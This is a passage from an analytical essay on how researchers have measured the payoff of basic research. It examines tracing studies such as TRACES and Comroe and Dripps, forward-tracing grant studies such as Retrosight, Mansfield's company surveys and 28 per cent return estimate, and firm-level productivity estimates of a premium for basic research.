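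This preference leaves the failure rate out of the results. Suppose a tracing includes 20 nonmission studies. Scientists in those fields might have carried out 40 studies at the time, or 40,000. In the first case, a funder could choose nonmission studies in those fields almost at random. In the second, a funder with even a slight ability to identify promising studies would do much better than one who chose at random. The chart would look the same in both cases. Adding more successful innovations would not help, because each new chart would also leave out the failures. A retrospective study of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's funder of risky technology, had the same weakness because it examined 49 projects and programmes out of hundreds.

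Kostoff pointed out that the studies also try to persuade the reader that the research was worth its cost without quantifying the cost, and usually without quantifying the benefits either. Even with perfect accounts, it would be hard to divide the benefits among researchers and funders. The events behind the pill or the video recorder involved many researchers over many years, some of them with several funders at once. If a university paid a chemist's salary, a foundation paid for the experiments and a company lent the equipment, all three could claim the whole discovery, and if each did, its value would be counted three times. Kostoff (1994), in *Assessing Research Impact*, called any such division very difficult and arbitrary, especially for individual projects.

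Tracing also leaves out some of the benefits of basic research. A discovery may improve a measuring instrument, which speeds up work in another field, which contributes to a product whose history nobody has traced. Kostoff cited a study of such networks in which the combined indirect effects of fundamental research could be very large. Tracing omits the training of researchers too, though it might record their discoveries. When Price spoke, his Air Force office was supporting the doctoral research of more than 1,000 students at any given time, many of whom went on to work for the Air Force or its contractors. These omissions make basic research look less valuable than it is, while leaving out failed research makes it look more valuable, and nobody knows which error is larger.

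The counterfactual is the hardest thing to establish. Tracing the history of ferrites shows that crystal chemistry came first, but not whether ferrites would have arrived later if one laboratory had closed. Historians can sometimes find evidence that rivals were close to the same result, but the studies were not designed to look for it. Even if every nonmission event in the chart had been indispensable, the chart would not show what directed research could have achieved with the same money. An electronics company that wanted a better magnetic material in 1920 might have paid for much of the same physics, or it might have spent the money on improving the materials it already had.

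## Tracing medical advances back to research, and grants forward to patients

Project Hindsight's finding that weapons owed little to recent basic science suited a wider mood in Washington. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that the country had done a great deal of basic research and that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps worried that officials would plan medical research based on a study of weapons. Though they did not dispute Hindsight's findings, they thought medicine needed its own evidence, and in 1976 they published some in the journal *Science*. Of the articles they judged essential to ten major medical advances, 41 per cent had no clinical aim and 62 per cent reported basic research. Supporters of basic medical research have often cited these figures since.

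### Ten advances and 529 articles

Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list the most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years. They then had 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio.

With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps worked out what doctors had needed to know before each of ten advances was possible. Open-heart surgery, for example, required blood typing, anaesthesia, anticoagulants, a way to ventilate a patient whose chest was open, and a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs. They examined about 4,000 articles on such topics and classed 529 as "key". A key article had either changed the direction of research that later mattered for one of the advances or supplied a fact, method, drug or idea that the advance needed.

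They counted an article as clinically oriented if its authors mentioned even a passing interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Articles on work done only in animals or cells could qualify, but speculation at the end of an article did not count. That left 217 articles, or 41 per cent, with no clinical orientation. The share ranged from 16 per cent for polio to 56 per cent for new diagnostic methods.

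The 62 per cent figure uses a different definition. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigators were trying to find the mechanism behind what they observed, whatever their purpose. By this definition, a cardiologist who studied how a drug lowers blood pressure in order to design a better one was doing basic research, though the OECD would probably call it applied. The 62 per cent consists of 37 per cent that had no clinical orientation and 25 per cent that did, so about four in ten of the "basic" entries were clinically oriented.

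The 41 per cent figure is therefore a better one to cite in defence of curiosity-driven research than the 62 per cent figure, but it is also uncertain. Some authors may have mentioned a disease only to please an editor, and others may have had a disease in mind, or had a sponsor who did, without mentioning it.

### An attempt to repeat the study

Richard Smith, who later edited the *British Medical Journal*, called the study "unscientific" in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). Comroe and Dripps did not report whether they approached only 40 physicians or approached more and heard back from 40. They also did not explain how they chose the physicians or combined the specialists' votes.

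Smith's complaints about the voting probably matter least, since few cardiologists would have left open-heart surgery off the list. The choice of articles matters more, and Comroe and Dripps reported little about that either. They sent some of their tables to outside reviewers, who picked an average of 8.4 key articles per table, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps. They did not report how often the two lists agreed. They admitted that many articles fitted no category neatly and that an analyst's expectations, which in their case were fairly clear, would influence the result.

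Smith had called for bigger and better studies, and in 2003 Grant and colleagues responded by trying to repeat the procedure for newborn intensive care. They were able to choose the advances by polling experts in three rounds, the last of which went to 1,758 British healthcare workers, 45 per cent of whom replied. The top three advances were mechanical ventilation, replacement surfactant (a substance that keeps a premature baby's air sacs from collapsing) and antenatal steroids, which doctors give to women at risk of an early birth so that the baby's lungs mature faster. After talking to their sponsors, the team added intravenous feeding and ultrasound.

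The team got stuck listing the essential knowledge behind each advance. When they applied the definition strictly, every advance had the same history, from a discovery through animal experiments and human trials to the clinic, but when they applied it loosely, there was no natural place to stop. Doctors had known about antenatal steroids for years, for example, but adopted them widely only after researchers pooled the results of earlier trials, so the statistical method for pooling trials counted as essential knowledge too. The team also couldn't find a way of choosing key papers that would lead another team to the same list. They concluded that the original study, as reported, was not "repeatable, reliable or valid", which means that nobody can check the 62 per cent figure, though it may still be right.

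Grant and colleagues then used citations to choose the papers. They collected articles published from 1995 to 1999 on each advance, gathered everything those articles cited, and kept the most-cited 5 per cent. They repeated this step twice to get four generations of papers. For surfactant, the 321 starting articles cited 5,402 different works, of which the team kept 306. They classified each paper by its journal, using a standard scale from "clinical observation" (such as the *British Medical Journal*) to "basic" (such as *Nature*).

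They reported that between 2 and 21 per cent of papers in the oldest generation were basic, though their table lists 23 per cent for antenatal steroids. The median paper in that generation appeared about 17 years before the median paper in the newest one. The gap ranged from 13 years for surfactant to 21 for intravenous feeding.

The 17 years covers three citation steps, and a fourth would have made it longer, so it is not the full time a discovery takes to reach patients. The history of antenatal steroids gives a better idea of that delay. In 1969 the obstetrician Graham Liggins was studying how hormones trigger labour in sheep, and noticed that the lambs born early had unusually well-aerated lungs. He and a colleague published a trial in women in 1972, but hospitals didn't use the treatment widely until the 1990s. Grant and colleagues considered the success of Liggins's work impossible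 to predict in 1969, so the case supports the claim that nobody can foresee the uses of research.

They also acknowledged weaknesses in their method and cautioned readers against over-interpreting the results. An expert who checked the newest papers on antenatal steroids found that a fifth were irrelevant. Classifying a paper by its journal is also crude, because journals publish a mixture of research.

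The neuroscientist Dario Ringach defended the original study in *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), written for Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research. He accepted that Comroe and Dripps had left out details but considered this a minor flaw, and he objected more strongly to the citation method. Comroe and Dripps had found only 21 key studies in electrocardiography between 1900 and 1967, so he argued that keeping 5 per cent of all cited papers mixes the few important ones with hundreds of unimportant ones. He also quoted an email in which Jonathan Grant described his own way of classifying research as "too crude". These criticisms of the low figure are fair, but they don't make the high figure checkable.

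### Why 62 per cent became 2 to 21

Grant and colleagues published enough detail for a rough recount. More than a third of the papers in their oldest generation appeared in journals that had no level on the scale. These papers lowered the basic share because they were included in the total but could not be classed as basic. The scale also has a level between basic and clinical called "clinical investigation". The team's example of a journal at that level was *Immunology*, but most of what it publishes is basic research, as a reader of Ringach's article pointed out. Comroe and Dripps would have counted much of it as basic too, because it is research into mechanisms.

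The table below shows the oldest generation of papers for each advance. The middle column leaves out papers with no level, and the last column also counts clinical investigation as basic.

| Advance | Basic, as published | Basic, among classified papers | Basic or clinical investigation, among classified papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 18% | 28% | 53% |
| Replacement surfactant | 21% | 39% | 72% |
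| Antenatal steroids | 23% | 37% | 73% |
| Intravenous feeding | 4% | 9% | 48% |
| Ultrasound | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Average of the five | 14% | 23% | 51% |

Broadening the definition of basic research raises the average from 14 to 51 per cent, which closes about three-quarters of the gap with Comroe and Dripps. The last column overstates the basic share, since some clinical investigation doesn't look for mechanisms. If only half of it looks for mechanisms, the change closes about half of the gap.

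Grant and colleagues tried authors' addresses as a second indicator, assuming that universities do basic research and hospitals do clinical research. Between 35 and 49 per cent of papers in the oldest generation came from a university and not a hospital. That is close to Comroe and Dripps's 41 per cent, although university departments also do plenty of clinical work.

The number of citation steps probably explains much of the remaining gap. Comroe and Dripps could go back as far as they liked, and their history of electrocardiography begins with ancient observations of electricity. Grant and colleagues started from papers of the late 1990s, when doctors were already using all five advances, and traced citations back three steps. For surfactant, this hardly reached the research that produced the treatment. The median paper in the oldest generation dates from 1983, three years after doctors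 in Japan published a trial of the treatment in newborn babies.

By the broad definition in the last column, the average basic share rises from 39 per cent in the newest generation to 51 per cent in the oldest, or about 4 points per step. At that rate, two or three more steps would reach 62 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the whole rise comes from the three lung treatments, while intravenous feeding and ultrasound barely change. The two studies also covered different fields and chose their papers differently, which a recount cannot correct.

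Even an agreed percentage would not show that basic research was a good use of money. Suppose 62 per cent of key articles really were basic. If basic research made up 30 per cent of all medical research at the time, it produced key articles at nearly four times the rate of other research. If it made up 80 per cent, it produced them at less than half the rate. As in TRACES, the researchers did not count the work that led nowhere, so the percentage alone does not show which case is closer to the truth.

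### Starting from the grants

Jonathan Grant and colleagues suggested tracing forward instead, from research to its results. A list of old grants includes the failures, because funders chose the projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. Grant later did this with other colleagues in Project Retrosight, which covered heart and stroke research in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

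*Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2014) started from a list of 1,347 grants that medical charities and public funders had awarded between 1989 and 1993. The researchers asked the lead scientists what had come of the grants, sorted them by country, size, type of research and a first estimate of impact, and drew at random from each group. This left 29 grants, 15 basic and 14 clinical. For each one, they interviewed the scientists and people who had used the work, analysed citations and wrote a detailed history, which outside experts reviewed. A panel of nine then rated every project from 0 to 9 on five kinds of benefit.

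| Average rating | Basic | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge produced | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Benefits for future research, including training | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Influence on policy and products | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Health benefits | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Wider economic benefits | 1.1 | 1.2 |

All 14 clinical projects had some effect outside academia, compared with 9 of the 15 basic ones. If the type of research made no difference, the chance that all six projects without such an effect would be basic is about 1 in 95. The ratings for knowledge and for health benefits were only weakly correlated (0.12), so funding the best science does not necessarily mean funding the science most likely to help patients.

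In one of the more surprising histories, a Canadian project on diseased arteries in salmon led to research that helped show that farmed salmon is a safe source of omega-3 fats. But the most useful clinical projects tended to have an obvious purpose. In Scotland, researchers worked closely with the ambulance service to evaluate the introduction of defibrillators in ambulances. Their results influenced resuscitation guidelines from 1992 onwards, and their patients made up a third of those in a major 1999 review.

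Wooding and colleagues also compared basic projects with each other, which bears more directly on whether researchers should ignore possible uses. All five of the basic projects with the most impact outside academia had a clear clinical motivation, compared with three of the six with the least. When projects were compared on academic impact, the figures were five of five and two of six. These results are weak evidence against the idea that thinking about use spoils basic science. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided about 1 time in 8 for impact outside academia and about 1 time in 22 for academic impact. The researchers also looked for features that the high-impact projects shared and then tested those features on the same projects, which makes chance patterns easy to find.

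### What 29 grants cannot show

Retrosight followed each grant for only 15 to 20 years. In TRACES, nonmission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and Liggins's sheep experiments took nearly as long to affect ordinary hospital practice. Clinical research starts closer to patients and reaches them sooner, so it would have looked more beneficial in Retrosight even if basic research eventually did more good. Wooding and colleagues acknowledged this.

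A small sample is also likely to miss rare, large successes. *Project Retrosight* (Pollitt, Wooding and colleagues, 2011) found that a minority of the projects it studied accounted for most of the economic benefits. Suppose one basic grant in 100 produces most of the benefit from basic research. A random sample of 15 would miss all such grants 86 per cent of the time, and the average return would look far too low. If the sample included one, the average would look far too high.

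The proportion of successes in the sample is also not an estimate of how often research succeeds, because Wooding and colleagues deliberately chose about equal numbers of grants with high and low expected impact to compare them. They could also choose only among scientists who had answered the survey. Of the 28 they first selected, six declined and three more case studies fell through, so they found replacements. If scientists with disappointing projects were less willing to discuss them, the sample would still have some of the survivorship bias that forward tracing is meant to remove.

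Every grant in the sample also came from a medical funder, so little or none of the research was chosen without regard to its field of use. One of the 15 basic grants went to Philip Barter, an Australian scientist who had noticed that something in blood plasma changed the size of the particles that carry "good" cholesterol. His work seems curiosity-driven because it followed up a chance observation, but his funder was the National Heart Foundation of Australia, and according to Pollitt and colleagues, presenting the work as relevant to heart disease made it easier to fund. Retrosight therefore compared clinical research with basic research in an area that sponsors had already picked. It did not compare either with work such as a physicist's study of surface tension, to which Ringach traces surfactant treatment.

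Finally, tracing forward, like tracing backward, does not show what would have happened without the research. The researchers could describe what a project contributed to a treatment, but not how long patients would have waited without it.

### Later studies in the same line

An earlier arthritis study by members of the same group had used hand-picked cases. RAND's *Mental Health Retrosight* (2013) traced 18 projects on schizophrenia and related subjects forward over 20 years and six current treatments backward. It again found that clinical research had done more for patients than basic research. But the researchers chose the 18 projects because they were high-profile, which lost the main advantage of starting from a list of grants.

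RAND's *Lessons from Three Retrosight Studies Suggest Taking a 'DECISIVE' Approach* combines the arthritis, heart and mental health studies into advice for funders. One recommendation is to fund clinical rather than basic research for greater impact on patients within 10 to 20 years. The time limit matters because none of the three studies tested what happens later.

The Cato Institute (2026) makes the much stronger claim that Americans' health would have been better if the federal government had spent its money on mission-driven instead of basic research, in 2024 and earlier years. The Retrosight studies support something like this for the first two decades after a grant. To support it in general, researchers would need to follow many more grants for much longer and estimate what the same money would have achieved in the other kind of research.

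## Company surveys on how much new products depend on academic research

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked companies what would have happened without academic research, a question the tracing studies had left open. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, reported that about 11 per cent of their new products and 9 per cent of their new processes would have arrived at least a year later without recent academic research. From their answers he estimated that academic research earned society a return of 28 per cent a year. President George H. W. Bush's administration cited the figure in two budgets to justify spending more on basic research.

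### The question and the answers

Mansfield surveyed a random sample of 76 large American manufacturers in seven industries, which accounted for about a third of those industries' sales. He asked their top research executives to estimate what share of the products and processes their firms introduced from 1975 to 1985 would have come at least a year later, if at all, without academic research done in the 15 years before launch.

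| Industry | Firms | Dependent products | Dependent processes | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing | 25 | 11% | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 6% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 15 | 4% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Instruments | 7 | 16% | 2% | 4.2 |
| Drugs | 6 | 27% | 29% | 8.8 |
| Metals | 6 | 13% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Oil | 3 | 1% | 1% | not reliable |
| Average of industries | | 11% | 9% | 7.0 |

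The averages give every industry equal weight, so six drug companies count for as much as 25 information-processing companies. Leaving out drugs lowers the averages to about 8.5 per cent of products and 5 per cent of processes. For each extra percentage point of sales that a firm spent on research, the share of its products that depended on academic research tended to be about two percentage points higher, though research spending explained only a tenth of the variation between firms. Mansfield thought firms that spent more on research kept closer track of academic work, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory that firms do research partly to learn from others.

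Another 8 per cent of products and 6 per cent of processes had "very substantial aid" from recent academic research. The firms could have developed these without it, but at much greater expense.

The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. An earlier study by Gellman Associates found that about 7 per cent of 121 innovations came from inventions conceived at universities. Mansfield's question also covered cases where academics supplied knowledge or instruments but not the invention. With silicones, for example, academic chemists worked out much of the chemistry and industry developed the products.

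The average lag of seven years is much shorter than the 20 to 30 years typical of nonmission research in TRACES, partly because Mansfield excluded research more than 15 years old and counted from the last academic finding that the product needed. Seven years is therefore the average delay after that last finding, among findings that industry used within 15 years.

In an update, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1998) repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. He described the overall results as very similar, though some industries had changed substantially. AcaWiki's summary of the update reports a rise in the share of innovations that depended on academic research and a significantly shorter lag. The rise may be partly because Mansfield replaced oil with machinery in the sample. Dropping oil from the original survey would by itself have raised the average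 for products from 11 to 13 per cent.

### Working out the 28 per cent

Mansfield calculated the return as in the chemical company example, by finding the interest rate that balances the cost against the delayed benefits. For the cost, he estimated average yearly spending on academic research from 1975 to 1978 in the OECD countries and the Soviet Union, leaving out psychology and the social sciences. This figure includes research that led nowhere, which avoids the survivorship bias of the tracing studies. It leaves out the earlier decades of science on which the research built, because he reasoned that policymakers deciding next year's budget cannot get back money already spent.

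The benefits begin after seven years, the average lag. They stop eight years later, because by then Mansfield assumed that industry or government would have made the same findings. The executives had put the delay at nine years or more. If *C* is the cost, *X* the yearly benefit and *i* the return, then:

*C* = *X* × [1/(1 + *i*)⁷ + 1/(1 + *i*)⁸ + … + 1/(1 + *i*)¹⁴]

To estimate *X*, Mansfield began with what dependent innovations introduced from 1982 to 1985 had earned in 1985. Major firms in the seven industries had sold about $24 billion of these products and saved $7.2 billion with these processes. He then made several adjustments:

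1. He converted the sales into profits, and subtracted the profits that older products lost to the new ones.
2. He added half of the profits and savings from innovations that had received "very substantial aid".
3. He doubled the result to allow for firms in other countries.
4. He added the benefits to the users of new products, which he put at eight times the innovators' profits.
5. He divided by four, because the 1985 figures covered four years' worth of innovations.

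A return of 28 per cent implies that each $100 of research brought benefits of about $143 a year for eight years. Discounted at 28 per cent a year to the time of the research, the first $143 is worth about $25, the last is worth less than $5, and all eight together are worth $100.

Most of the $143 comes from the fourth adjustment. Mansfield calculated that the return would be 10 per cent without any benefits to users, which implies only $33 a year. The other $110 is what users gained beyond what they paid, mainly from lower prices and better products. He took the ratio of eight to one from an earlier study of industrial innovations. When he checked it on ten randomly chosen products that depended on academic research, the ratio was higher for all ten. Users clearly gain, as customers did in Arrow's example of the radical invention, so 10 per cent is too low. But in *Microeconomic Policy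 and Technological Change*, Mansfield called studies of the returns on industrial research, including his own, "very frail reeds" for policy.

A new product also needs development, factories and marketing, and *C* includes none of these costs. Mansfield allowed for them by holding the benefits at their average for the first four years after launch, although in studies of 53 earlier innovations the benefits had kept rising. Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, a memorandum for the Congressional Budget Office, reports Mansfield's argument that this amounts to crediting the firms with a 50 per cent return on their own investment. Most studies put that return lower, so the estimate seems cautious on this point.

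The table below changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that combines two. Mansfield published the first five rates. The others come from solving his equation with the implied benefit of $143.

| Assumption | Return |
|---|---|
| Mansfield's main estimate | 28% |
| Research cost a quarter more than estimated | 25% |
| No credit for innovations with "very substantial aid" | 23% |
| No benefits to users | 10% |
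| No benefits to users and no credit for "aid" | 5% |
| No benefits from firms outside the United States | about 19% |
| Lag of 14 years instead of 7 | about 15% |
| Innovations delayed by 3 years instead of 8 | about 20% |
| Innovations delayed by 1 year | about 5% |

Mansfield wrote that assuming a three-year delay would change the findings relatively little, but by his equation the return falls by more than a quarter. Assuming a one-year delay, the shortest the survey counted, removes most of the return. The estimate therefore depends on the executives' guess about how long new products would have been delayed without academic research.

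The firms' estimates may be too high. Mansfield's calculation assumes that academic research stops and that the people and money behind it cannot be used for similar work elsewhere. If universities closed their laboratories, some of the scientists would take jobs in industry, and firms would have more reason to do the missing research themselves. Even so, Mansfield gave a good reason to expect a long delay. Much of the research was of little direct use to any one firm, or firms had no way to keep the benefits, which is the problem Nelson and Arrow described.

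### The Congressional Budget Office's review

The House science committee asked the Congressional Budget Office whether the 28 per cent figure was accurate and whether it was useful for setting budgets. Webre judged that academic research had probably earned a high return, but that nobody should rely on the exact number. Sampling error alone was considerable. Mansfield himself calculated a 97.5 per cent chance that the return exceeded 15 per cent, provided all his assumptions held.

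The main objection to the usefulness of the 28 per cent estimate was that it is an average return, as Mansfield had also said. Webre argued that the next dollar might earn less because it would mostly go to unknown researchers at the start of their careers. The academics whose work firms used most already received a disproportionate share of federal and industry money, so a change in the budget would affect them less. The argument is reasonable in the short run, but famous academics were once unknown too, so a cut that drives out beginners could reduce the supply of useful research 20 years later. Spending on academic research had also grown by about a quarter relative to the economy between the period Mansfield studied and 1993, so the marginal return may have changed.

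Webre also argued that the 15-year limit makes the method unsuitable for judging basic research, whose results may take longer to reach the market. His example was the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator then under construction in Texas, which few supporters expected to have commercial effects within 15 years. Mansfield had left out later benefits partly because he thought they would barely affect his estimate. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, a dollar of benefit 20 years from now is worth about 3 cents today. The arithmetic is correct, but a method built on high rates of return will undervalue research that takes decades to become useful, unless the eventual benefits are enormous.

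Webre wrote that Mansfield had counted the cost of research worldwide but the benefits only for American firms, which would make the estimate too low. But in the published calculation, Mansfield doubled the American benefits to represent the world. The doubling is a rough guess, but it removes most of the bias.

Mansfield did not count the benefit of training students, which lowers his estimate of the return. He also left out the cost of federal laboratories that academics use without charge, which raises it. In 1991 the federally funded centres run by universities spent $4.8 billion, compared with $17.2 billion spent by the universities themselves. Counting all of the centres' spending would raise the cost by about a quarter and lower the return to about 25 per cent, although much of their work has nothing to do with academic research.

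The most important finding for basic research came from a second survey, which Mansfield later published in *Academic Research Underlying Industrial Innovations* (1995). He asked 66 firms to name the five academics whose work had contributed most to their products in the 1980s. According to Webre, who saw the results early, most of the 321 academics named worked in applied fields such as engineering, computer science and chemistry. Webre suggested that the 28 per cent figure might better be called the return on academic research in those fields.

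The calculation does not quite fit that label, since *C* covers physics and biology as well as engineering. If applied fields received half of the money and produced all of the benefits, their return would be about 38 per cent, and the other half would have earned nothing within 15 years. Research in an applied field can also be basic. American universities classified nearly three-quarters of their research spending as basic in 2002, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Impact of Academic Research on Industrial Performance*, and that share may well include an engineering professor's research on why metals crack.

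Webre contrasted Mansfield's result with the very low or even negative economic returns that studies had generally found for research done under federal contract. This contrast is weak evidence for letting scientists choose their own research, because most of the contract work was for defence and space, where the purpose was a weapon or a spacecraft and not a commercial product. Webre also made exceptions for health and agriculture, where governments fund research for practical reasons and it has paid off.

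### The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys

Two larger surveys asked research managers how much public research mattered to their work in general. Richard Nelson helped to run both.

The Yale survey covered managers in more than a hundred manufacturing industries in the 1980s. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) used it to study how well companies can keep the profits from their inventions. Klevorick, Levin and colleagues, in *On the Sources and Significance of Interindustry Differences in Technological Opportunities*, used it to explain why invention is easier in some industries than in others. They measured three sources of opportunity: advances in science, technology from other industries and institutions, and the industry's own earlier progress.

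The Carnegie Mellon survey followed in 1994, with responses from nearly 1,500 companies. In *Links and Impacts* (2002), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh analyzed 1,267 of the responses, from 34 groups of manufacturing industries, and defined public research as the work of universities and government laboratories. In 26 of the 34 groups, at least half of the managers rated at least one field of public research as moderately important or better, according to *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

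Projects rarely started from public research. When managers listed the sources of new projects outside their own laboratories, 90 per cent included customers and 74 per cent included the firm's manufacturing operations. Walsh (2001), in *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*, ranked university research fourth, behind customers, manufacturing operations and joint ventures. Public research helped firms finish existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones. Similarly, the Materials Advisory Board found in the 1960s that engineers with an urgent problem went looking for existing science.

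Drug companies again stood out as the heaviest users, but the rankings of other industries varied with the question. Managers in petroleum, steel and machine tools were next after drugs in crediting universities with suggesting projects. Makers of cars and trucks came first for help in completing projects. Walsh found no correlation between an industry's use of university research and whether it was high-tech or mature. Petroleum's high ranking is surprising, because Mansfield's oil companies said that only 1 per cent of their innovations depended on academic research. Mansfield sampled only three oil companies, which may not have been typical. Academics may also give an oil company ideas for projects that it could have completed without them.

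The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) compared both surveys and found that nearly all the fields managers rated highly were in engineering or applied science. Chemistry was the main exception among the basic sciences. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, materials science was important to the widest range of industries, followed by computer science, while biology mattered a great deal to drug companies.

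Research results mostly reached firms through open channels. Publications came first in Walsh's ranking, followed by informal conversations with academics, conferences and consulting. Hiring came lower, and patents and licences were at the bottom. Drug companies relied on patents and licences more than other firms did, but even they rated publications and conferences higher. These rankings are more than 30 years old, and patents may matter more today, because American universities obtained over 3,700 patents in the 2000 fiscal year, up from fewer than 250 a year before 1980.

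The low ranking for hiring seems to contradict Pavitt, who thought trained people were the main benefit companies got from basic research. The two are compatible if the managers were thinking of new graduates as a source of news about research. A company also needs trained scientists to read the publications at the top of the list, and most of these scientists learned to do so at a university.

Walsh reports, from managers' answers, that 29 per cent of American manufacturing used findings from university research and 22 per cent used instruments or techniques from it, but only 8 per cent used prototypes. The last figure is close to the 7 per cent of innovations that Gellman Associates traced to university inventions. Companies seldom got finished inventions from academics, and got knowledge or tools much more often.

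### A later survey in Germany

In *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, Beise and Stahl asked 2,300 companies a question similar to Mansfield's about innovations from 1993 to 1995. Fewer than a tenth of the innovating firms had introduced anything they would not have developed without public research. Such products made up about 5 per cent of all new-product sales.

The German figure of 5 per cent of new-product sales looks lower than the American one. In Mansfield's survey, dependent products introduced in the previous four years made up 3 per cent of all sales, including sales of old products. That is more than 5 per cent of new-product sales unless new products made up at least 60 per cent of all sales, which is unlikely. But Mansfield also counted products that would have arrived a year late without the research, which Beise and Stahl excluded. In both surveys, most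 new products did not depend on recent public research in any way that managers could identify.

### What managers can and cannot report

Research managers know which papers their team read, which professors it called and roughly how a project would have gone without them. On these points, their survey answers are probably better evidence than a historian's reconstruction decades later. Mansfield's firms also chose their examples from everything they had launched in the period, whereas the tracing studies started from a few famous successes.

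Managers are much less likely to know about research several steps removed from their products. A company that makes a better alloy may credit a materials scientist without knowing that the scientist relied on a physicist's theory. The National Research Council gives this as a reason not to conclude from the surveys that physics and mathematics contribute little to industry. Results in these fields take a long time to affect products, and often reach companies only after engineers have built them into their own fields. Walsh acknowledged that the Carnegie Mellon survey captured new research and not the accumulated body of earlier work. The National Academy of Engineering gives the example of a programmer writing an online ordering system, who draws on many academic contributions to chips, software and the internet but might reasonably say that the system owes nothing to recent university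 research.

This gap makes the surveys a poor guide to how much physics a country should fund. Nobody has measured the missing contribution, so the gap is not evidence that it is large, and filling the gap with a prior guess would be a mistake.

The surveys also can't show whether academics did better by following their curiosity, because Mansfield did not measure who set the research agenda. Webre wrote that Vannevar Bush had promised rewards if scientists were left "to set their own agenda", and that Mansfield had shown academic scientists delivering them. The academics whom firms named had substantial continuing relationships with industry, and most of their money came from federal agencies, often two or more at once. They said that the agencies paid for their more fundamental work and industry for the more applied, with a great deal of interaction between the two. Mansfield pointed out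 that academics often respond to problems that companies have run into, and that his calculation would be just as valid if all the research had begun that way.

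## Whether firms that do basic research are more productive

Mansfield's surveys of what companies gain from university research relied on managers' memories, but economists can use company accounts to study the basic research that companies do themselves. Most studies find that firms that spend a larger share of their research budget on basic research get more output from the same workers, equipment and total research spending, often by a wide margin. Griliches (1986), in *Productivity, R&D, and Basic Research at the Firm Level in the 1970s*, estimated that a dollar of basic research added as much to output as $3.50 to $5.50 of other research. The estimate is large enough to raise the question of why companies did so little basic research.

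### Turning a coefficient into a premium

The usual method starts from a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its labour, its capital and the research it has accumulated. Economists first used such methods for research as a whole. Mansfield put the return on an additional dollar of research at 40 per cent or more in the petroleum industry and about 30 per cent in chemicals. To examine basic research separately, they add a term for its share of the total:

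log *Y* = *a* + *b* log *L* + *c* log *C* + *α* log *K* + *αδs*

*Y* is output, *L* is labour, *C* is capital, *K* is accumulated research and *s* is the share of research that is basic. If *K* rises by 1 per cent and *s* stays the same, output rises by *α* per cent. The premium, *δ*, is how much more a dollar of basic research counts than a dollar of other research. Griliches calculated *K* by adding up past research spending and writing off 15 per cent of the total each year.

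If a firm has accumulated $100 million of research, $10 million of it basic, and the premium is 3, each basic dollar counts as much as four dollars of other research. The firm then has the equivalent of 90 + 4 × 10 = $130 million of ordinary research, or 100 × (1 + 3 × 0.1). For small shares, the logarithm of 1 + *δs* is close to *δs*, which gives the last term of the equation.

Economists cannot observe the premium directly, so they infer it from the coefficients on log *K* and *s*. If, across many firms, these are 0.10 and 0.30, dividing the second by the first gives a premium of 3. Moving $1 million of the firm's research from applied to basic would then raise its output by about 0.3 per cent, whereas adding $1 million without changing the mix would raise it by only 0.1 per cent. Because the premium is a ratio, it is sensitive to errors in either coefficient. If the true coefficient on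 log *K* were 0.15, the premium would be 2.

Output here means the firm's own sales or value added (sales minus the cost of materials), so the premium is private. It leaves out what customers and competitors gain and includes any sales the firm took from a competitor.

### Estimates for American companies

Mansfield's *Basic Research and Productivity Increase in Manufacturing* (1980) was the first major paper to report a premium for basic research. According to Griliches, Mansfield used data on 20 industries from 1948 to 1966 and on 16 firms from 1960 to 1976, and found a premium of about 2 to 1 for industries and 16 to 1 for firms. Albert Link got similar results in 1981 for 55 firms. With so few firms, one or two unusual companies could account for much of the premium.

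Griliches had data on about 1,000 of the largest American manufacturers, from government surveys that ran from 1957 to 1977. He compared firms with each other in 1967, 1972 and 1977, and five of the six estimates in his table imply premiums of 2.5 to 4.5. The sixth, from the largest sample in that comparison (652 firms), implies a premium of about 1.7. That estimate and the two from his smallest sample are too imprecise to rule out a premium of zero.

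Griliches then looked at growth from 1966 to 1977. The average firm spent 2.6 per cent of its research money on basic work. Raising that share to 9.7 per cent was associated with productivity growth about 0.4 percentage points a year faster. Griliches compared this with spending the same extra money on research in general, which would raise productivity once, by 1.25 per cent. Treating the faster growth as permanent and discounting it at 5 per cent a year, he estimated that the gain from basic research was 7 times as large. When he compared firms only with others in the same industry, it was 3.2 times as large.

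Both ratios depend on the growth lasting forever. If it lasted ten years, they would be about 2.6 to 1 and 1.2 to 1.

Lichtenberg and Siegel (1991), in *The Impact of R&D Investment on Productivity*, used confidential census data for 1972 to 1985 and also found a premium for basic research. The premium remained after they adjusted for outliers, which matters because a few companies do most of the basic research. Their data probably included many of the same large firms as Griliches's, so the two studies are not fully independent.

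### A premium that companies did not collect

The size of these premiums is a reason to doubt them. Griliches put the average return on research at about 33 per cent a year in 1977. With a premium of 4.5, basic research would have earned the firms themselves roughly 160 per cent a year, yet they spent less than 3 per cent of their research budgets on it.

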